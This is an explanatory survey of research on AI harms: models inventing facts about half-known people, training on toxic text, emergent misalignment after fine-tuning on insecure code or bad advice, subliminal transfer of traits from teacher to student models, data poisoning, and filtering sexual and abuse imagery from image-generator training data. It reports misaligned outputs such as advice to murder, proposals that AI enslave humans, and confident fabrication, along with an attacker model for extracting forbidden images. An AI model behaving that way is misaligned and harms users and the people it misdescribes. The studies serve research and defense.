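A model can abstain sensibly only if something inside it distinguishes people it has learned about from people it hasn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a distinction in Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that responded to one group and not the other. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

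Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. In the smallest model, strengthening the unknown-name feature produced refusals almost every time, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Still, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when they strengthened this feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tried.

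The base model's features for recognising names also controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining had already given the model a way to recognise names, and post-training apparently connected it to refusing. This is good evidence that inventing facts about people the model doesn't recognise is partly a default property, because the developer decides in post-training what the model does when it fails to recognise a name.

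Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude. According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, a "can't answer" circuit keeps Claude from answering unless features that respond to known names are active. When the researchers suppressed the circuit and activated those features for a fictitious person named Michael Batkin, Claude confidently invented facts about him.

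This suggests how a model can confidently invent facts about someone whose name is only half familiar. It may recognise the name without knowing the answer to a particular question about the person. Three short items in a local paper may be enough to make the councillor's name count as known and switch off the refusal, but they may not include what the user asked about. The model then fills the gap with whatever usually follows in texts about councillors. The same might happen with a private person who shares a name with a celebrity. This explanation is plausible, but Ferrando and colleagues did not test it. They discarded the half-familiar names that fell between known and unknown.

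### Why models guess

Language models often answer questions even when they may partly recognise that they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

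They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors in models from four companies. Each model answered a question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

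| Model | Correct, normally | Correct, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude, which already abstained more often. Every model also lost some correct answers, so a company that adopted the check would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. These drawbacks and the extra computation are hardly prohibitive, and a developer could apply the check only to questions about named people, where mistakes do the most damage. By the feasible-alternative test, a large share of these errors was avoidable.

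The tests deserve some of the blame, since a company whose model abstains more than its competitors' models may lose customers. But no company has to select its models by accuracy alone. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on the same leaderboards, and an explanation that blames the whole field's scoring is convenient for any one developer.

### How far the rates differ

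OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) has the clearest comparison between models of similar ability, with SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Their accuracy was similar, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors, mostly because it abstained far less often. When the newer model answered, it was still wrong more than half the time.

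Their biographies differed even more on FActScore, a test that checks the individual claims in biographies written by a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results with and without web search.

| Model | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

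Without search, o4-mini's error rate was ten times that of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although OpenAI released them less than four months apart and they scored about the same on SimpleQA. Greater general ability did not ensure fewer errors either. GPT-4o, an older model than o3, had an error rate of only 5.6%. Most of the gap must come from how OpenAI trained these models, since a limit that applied to all language models would have affected them equally.

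Search cut the rate for o4-mini from 37.7% to 5.1%, so connecting a chatbot to the web can matter about as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a similar gain between models, with GPT-5's answers in thinking mode about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error when both used search on ordinary users' questions. Search probably helps least with people like the councillor, about whom there is little to find. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to guess will still do so when search finds nothing.

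Results on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, are less encouraging. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) repeats hallucination rates from a social media post: 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3, and 48% for o4-mini. Anand, who compiled rates from OpenAI's model cards for the software firm AIMon, also lists 48% for o4-mini, and 19% for GPT-4.5. These numbers are second-hand and can't be compared with the biography rates because the tests differ. But an increase from one generation to the next is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit.

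Differences between companies were just as large in 2026. The website Live in the Future gives results from AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, for three models with similar overall ability scores. The hallucination rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% must be a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. On that reading, GPT-5.5 usually made up an answer when it didn't know one, while Claude usually declined to answer. The site is little known and its accuracy figures for the other two models are approximate, but the pattern agrees with the abstention results from SimpleQA.

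OpenAI's newest models make fewer errors still, but it is unclear how much they have improved on statements about people. OpenAI now tests models by rerunning conversations in which users flagged a factual mistake. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on these cases, and larger models did better than smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer errors for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI warns that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Neither card gives a separate rate for statements about people, so the 2025 biography figures are still OpenAI's most recent ones that bear directly on someone in the councillor's position.

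## Training experiments on violent, hateful and sexual text

A language model can invent a crime that nobody ever wrote about, but when it produces insults and threats, the training data is an obvious possible cause. The web contains plenty of both, and a developer can remove some of them before pretraining. Researchers test how much a developer's choice affects the output by training several models that differ only in that choice and comparing what they write.

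*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested language models by giving them the openings of sentences to continue. The models sometimes continued even harmless openings with toxic text, meaning text that was rude, hateful or threatening. Further training made them less likely to write such text unprompted, but an opening could still lead them to produce it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that larger models were not reliably less toxic.

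*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering toxic text out of training data lowered the risk of toxic output. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects.

Filtering also shrinks the training set, which could itself hurt performance. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having less text, using very small models. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful. Removing them clearly reduced bias and slightly hurt performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less. At this scale, the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias, while the loss in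 performance came from having less text.

### Removing, rewriting or keeping harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried several alternatives to simply removing harmful text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A separate model rewrote passages scoring 1 to 3 so that they explained the subject carefully. A web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation between a parent and a child. The researchers turned passages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into moral lessons written like web articles. In another variant, they scattered a warning marker through harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from continuations that make the marker likely.

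All the models then received the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, they all almost never complied with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then trained them further on school mathematics problems. Training on harmless material like this often weakens refusals, so it tests how durable a model's safety is.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with, after the mathematics training |
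|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible, but strict filtering also removes factual content, so the cause is uncertain. The markers had to be used from the start of training. When the researchers introduced them only in instruction training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

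Li and colleagues instead added toxic text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25%. The models then continued 3,000 openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, and an automatic tool scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Filtered text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
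|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples mixes toxicity up with other concepts, which makes steering imprecise. In support, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly better from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data than from that of a model trained without it. The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's ability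 to predict ordinary text more than the other model's.

The two research teams agree that a model trained without any harmful material is harder to make safe, although their advice seems opposite. Maini and colleagues rewrite and label the material before training on it, whereas Li and colleagues train on it raw and suppress its effects afterwards. They also measured different outcomes, politeness and compliance with dangerous requests, and a model can write politely while still complying.

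Both papers also assume that post-training hides what a model learned in pretraining rather than removing it. If that is right, raw 4chan posts are risky to include in the training data of an open-weight model, because anyone can switch off the steering or fine-tune the model again. Li and colleagues did not test whether their treatments hold up after further training on harmless data. Their untreated 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the one trained on filtered text, so adding such data makes sense only for a developer that also treats the model afterwards. A critic who blames a company for leaving toxic text in its data therefore needs to know what the company did to the model after pretraining.

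### The same post-training on different pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the pretraining and kept the post-training the same. They made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then trained all six copies to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, they gave every copy the same general preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers.

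After instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The mathematics copy and the three others gained little or no protection. Safety text helped only if it came last in pretraining.

The ordinary preference training did more damage than the choice of text could prevent. Even the best-protected copy lost 24 points, about three times the difference between the two copies. A later training step unrelated to safety can therefore remove much of a model's caution, and the developer would notice only by testing the model again.

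### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also lead a well-behaved model to produce violent text when none of the new examples is violent. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not requested and the answers did not mention. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning malicious or harmful ones, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. These included violent advice and proposals that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

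*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests produced no broad misalignment. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The faulty code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that it depends on whether the answers imply bad intentions, as they do when an assistant slips dangerous code to a user who trusts it.

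Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests was about as susceptible as the normal one, so earlier safety training neither caused nor prevented the effect. Safety training did offer some protection when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy.

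Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad fine-tuning and strengthened each one in the original model. A "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is active mainly on the speech of morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

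These results suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate villains, because villains would give such advice, and the model picks up their other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. These findings don't show that deleting such documents would prevent the problem. Testing that would require pretraining a model without them, and the model might well become worse at understanding fiction.

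Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method that starts from a trait's description in words. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. Software collects the model's internal activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

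Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also monitor activity along the vector, for example to see whether fine-tuning has made a model more malicious.

Ordinary training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues cut their misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with only about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, although the original fault had been in code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, where good examples of almost any kind removed most of the misalignment. The readiness to play a villain may follow from ordinary pretraining, but it is largely a default that developers can change with a small amount of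 further training.

### Whether a developer could have foreseen it

Before 2025, probably nobody would have predicted that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to predict the result in a survey registered before the experiments. The blog post is unsigned and weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues also called the effect surprising. Even so, a developer that had accidentally fine-tuned a model this way could have discovered the damage by testing it on a range of questions before release, since a 20% failure rate is hard to miss with the right questions.

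Since publication, developers have had good reason to expect the general problem, and they know more about where to look for it. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task than to the same subject. Training on bad medical advice, for example, would affect financial advice more than medical summaries. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterward. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared at higher percentages, 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

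Standard tests can still miss misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models became significantly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such mixing can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked it to format them like computer code. The educational control had at first seemed reassuring, but after GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on those examples, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned a class.

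The same researchers separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the system prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that told it to be malicious, a technique intended to stop bad behaviour from spreading to other situations. When they then tried other system prompts, misalignment was especially high with one that described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", wording that xAI had given Grok before its antisemitic posts of July 2025. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version fine-tuned on secure code became misaligned under the same prompt.

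In this experiment the system prompt and the flawed fine-tuning were both necessary, so by Chockler and Halpern's test each has a responsibility of 1. If a company deletes a line from the system prompt and a bad answer disappears, that doesn't show that the model's training was sound. The experiment also doesn't show that Grok's fine-tuning was flawed, since a different model can react to the same words for other reasons.

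### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Filtering works only on material that the filter can recognise. Companies often train a "student" model on text from a "teacher" model (distillation). Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can pick up traits the text never mentions, which they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the later *Nature* paper, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

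Violent tendencies also passed from teacher models to students. Scientific American reported that the researchers trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher after removing those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students still gave harmful answers more often. One told a user who was fed up with her husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", according to Live Science. Cloud's explanation is that training a student to resemble its teacher in one respect tends to make it similar in others. This mainly happens when both start from the same model.

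In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training.

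Newer experiments show that a teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and none with a man's name. Another student learned to cheat at chess, and tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. All these students used LoRA, so the results don't answer the objection from Nief and colleagues. The original result on GPT-4.1 doesn't settle it either, because OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works.

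Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can spread from teacher to student even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it, so there is no teacher's text to filter. A developer can still test the teacher for violent or hateful answers before using it, which is a more promising safeguard than examining the numbers. Which model a violent answer came from makes no difference to the user who receives it, but it does matter when judging a company that filtered its data carefully and never checked the teacher.

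### What carries over to commercial models

The pretraining experiments used models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and their results may not hold for larger ones. Lu and colleagues found that the protection from safety text almost vanished when the same 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion others instead of 49 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a related pattern for planted text that favoured one name over another. About 40% of its effect survived instruction training in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% survived in one with 1.3 billion. The effect before instruction training was roughly the same across model sizes, so the larger models had still learned from the planted text. The study tested a preference between names, not violent text, but it gives some reason to expect post-training to matter more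 in larger models, at least for people who use the finished product and not the raw pretrained model.

The fine-tuning experiments include commercial models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so they show what can happen in those models without extrapolating from others. Their data are less realistic, since few companies would knowingly train a chatbot on 6,000 pieces of bad advice. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

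There is much less evidence on sexual text. *Safety Pretraining* included sexual requests in its refusal dialogues, but its main results combine all kinds of harmful requests in one figure. Li and colleagues' toxicity scores don't separate sexual language from insults and threats. A company might permit sexual fiction for adults while forbidding threats, so a general toxicity score could count permitted text as a failure. Researchers have studied the removal of sexual material more directly in image generators.

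For large commercial models, experiments like these are most useful for showing that a safer alternative exists and roughly what developers give up by choosing it. They can't show which decision caused a particular violent answer from a particular chatbot. That would require retraining the chatbot with one decision changed, and usually only its developer has the necessary data and computers.

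## Training experiments on sexual and violent images

Researchers have studied sexual material more closely in image generators than in chatbots, partly because some of the training data is public. LAION, a nonprofit, has published enormous lists of links to web images with their captions. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, was trained on images from one of these lists, so outsiders can check what went into it, which they can't do for Grok or OpenAI's DALL-E.

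### What the web images contained

Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, and found pornography, images of rape, and racist slurs. LAION later built much larger sets, and Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, checked whether the data had improved with size. They ran a sample of millions of captions from LAION-400M and from a set of 2 billion through a program that detects hateful and aggressive language. Such captions were nearly 12% more common in the larger set, though hateful ones still made up only about 0.7% of it. LAION had also relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its image, so size may not be the cause. Filtering out sexual images left some of the hateful captions in place.

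In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, so the researchers did not have to view them. The search found many hundreds of known abuse images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports more than 3,000 suspected images.

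LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel (LAION, 2024). Many of those links were probably dead already. A stricter version also leaves out about 3% of the original links to remove most of the pornography. LAION concluded that the best available filters were not reliable enough by themselves to keep abuse material out of web data. Thiel had also recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, took version 1.5 off the model-sharing site Hugging Face (PetaPixel, *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM*, 2024), but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

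It is unclear how much these images affected what the models can do. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers thought the images probably contributed to harmful output. But Thiel measured what the dataset contained and did not compare models trained with and without the abuse images. Even if all 2,236 links led to such images, they would be about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. A model might produce similar images without them, by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. Using the abuse images wronged the children in them, whether or not it changed the model.

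There was far more adult pornography, and its presence was more clearly the developers' choice. LAION had labelled probable sexual images in LAION-5B but left them in so that each user of the dataset could decide whether to include them. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models did not exclude them.

### Images that nobody requested

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 made inappropriate images without its safeguards. They collected 4,703 requests written by real users, a test set known as I2P, and generated ten images for each. They used one classifier to detect nudity and another to detect offensive or disturbing content more broadly. Together, the classifiers flagged 39% of all the images, 35% of those in the sexual category and 43% of those in the violent category. An automatic tool found toxic language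 in only 1.5% of the requests.

Schramowski and colleagues found the requests by searching a public gallery for images on harmful themes. These requests were likely to produce offensive images, so the 39% figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests. Their classifiers also flagged roughly 9% of harmless images, which would put the true share closer to a third. The low share of toxic requests shows that a list of banned words would make a poor input filter, but it doesn't show that users were surprised by what they got, because a politely worded request can still ask for something gory.

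A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence of unrequested nudity. The researchers gave the model short, ambiguous requests that differed only in the country they named, and made 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images contained nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. Among the 100 training images that best matched the request for Japan, about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% for all the countries. The model had apparently learned to associate Japan with nudity from the captions that people on the web attach to pictures of Asian women.

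Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, found a similar difference between girls and boys. They gave two image generators prompts that mentioned only a person's age and sex, then used a classifier to detect sexualised images. The rate for girls reached 73% in VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator, and 42% in Stable Diffusion, while the rate for boys never exceeded 9%. Classifiers make mistakes, but a general tendency to flag harmless pictures is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the sexes.

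Both generators relied on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million examples to match images with captions. Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models and found that most of them associated sexual descriptions more strongly with ordinary photographs of businesswomen and female doctors than with photographs of men in the same professions. Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret requests, so some of the problem may come from OpenAI's training data, though Stable Diffusion's developers chose to use that component.

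OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports the same tendency in an early version of the product, which sometimes responded to harmless requests with suggestive images, especially of women. OpenAI then added a classifier that checks each image. If it detects something suggestive, the system generates the image again while steering away from whatever triggered the classifier. On requests chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7% in the version OpenAI launched. The tendency to sexualise women is therefore largely a default property. OpenAI's 2026 results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't update the 0.7% figure, because they come from requests meant to produce forbidden images.

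### Filtering sexual and violent images

For DALL-E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI removed sexual and violent images before training. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, then had people label the cases that were difficult for the classifiers. OpenAI set the classifiers to remove nearly all forbidden images, even if that meant losing many harmless ones, because it reasoned that it is easy to teach a model something later but hard to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless.

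To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for explicit or graphic images, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and less graphic ones. The comparison was controlled, but OpenAI described the result only in words and gave no rates.

The unfiltered model favoured men when drawing chief executives, and the filtered model also drew them almost only as men. Filtering had removed 14% of the captions containing "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man". OpenAI suggested that this happened because the web shows women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

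OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of what is left, but counting every dog twice restores the balance. In practice, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the ratio:

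weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the original data by only about 1%, so OpenAI could mostly correct the bias that filtering had caused.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. This gave the model more training data and reduced its bias against generating women. The early model could still make sexual images, so OpenAI relied more on safeguards outside it, including a new classifier for finished images. OpenAI raised the classifier's detection rate from 73.5% to 93.9% on images from an early trial, and lowered its false alarm rate from 22.3% to 10.4% on a separate test set.

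The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images with a high score for sexual content before training, unlike the developers of version 1. Schramowski and colleagues tested both versions and also tried steering each model away from a written list of unwanted themes while it generated images.

| Share of images flagged | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | 1.4 with steering | 2.0 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
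| Requests in the sexual category | 35% | 29% | 6% | 5% |
| Requests in the violent category | 43% | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Nudity in the test of 50 countries | 36% | 12% | 9% | 6% |

Unrequested nudity fell by two thirds after filtering in the test of 50 countries. The drop in the sexual category was smaller, partly because images in that category also counted if the classifier for disturbing content flagged them. Violent images, which the developers had not targeted, were as common as before. The comparison isn't controlled, since version 2 also used a different component for interpreting requests, whose training data the developers had not filtered. Later researchers found that version 2 could still produce sexually explicit images.

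Steering worked better than filtering in these tests, and people who compared the images did not think steering had made them worse. Steering depends on the model having learned what to avoid, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data. Li and colleagues made much the same argument about toxic text, and their proposal has the same weakness in open-weight models.

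### Removing children from the training data

A developer that wants its model to make sexual images of adults could try removing images of children from the training data. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Removing known abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine children and adult sexual content even if it has only seen them separately.

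Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this measure. They began by defining security as a game between the developer and someone who wants a forbidden image. This adversary may first modify the model, if they have access to its parameters. They then submit a request and win if the resulting image shows what they wanted. If r is the chance of winning with one image, the chance of winning at least once in n independent attempts is:

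1 − (1 − r)^n

For example, if r is 0.23, the chance is 94.4% after 11 attempts and 95.7% after 12. Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts needed to reach 95%, which here would be 12. They call a model secure against a given adversary if

time to modify the model + time per attempt × attempts needed ≥ a limit set by the developer

If the limit were 20 years, each attempt took ten seconds, and the adversary did not modify the model, r would have to be below about 1 in 21 million. A filter that makes a forbidden image ten times rarer may still fall far short of this standard.

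The researchers next tried more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images, including age estimation from faces, word lists for captions, and models that answer questions about pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the images with children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35% of the images that showed people but no children. It would miss millions of children in a dataset of billions of images. More accurate methods were also expensive. For a second dataset of 34 million images, the best method would have cost about $23,000 and taken over 30 years if it checked the images one at a time, so Creţu and colleagues used a cheaper method, which found 87.3% of the images with children.

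They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. Because experiments on abuse imagery would be unethical and illegal, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether viewers think the person is a child. Paid raters judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

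| Filtered model | Attempts needed, smaller dataset | Attempts needed, larger dataset | Apparent age compared with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With requests written by the researchers | 12 | 9 | 7.9 and 7.3 years older |
| With requests improved by software | 9 | 7 | 6.5 and 6.6 years older |
| After fine-tuning on images of children | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model | 2.6 and 3.3 years older |

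Filtering raised the average apparent age from about 7 to about 15 with the researchers' own requests. But a 15-year-old is still a child, and a dozen attempts would not stop someone determined. Models trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, probably because more images of children remained after filtering, an estimated 519,000 compared with 9,800. Commercial models train on far more images than either dataset contains. The filter made no significant difference when the researchers adapted the models to depict particular children, though this test used few images and five raters from the research team.

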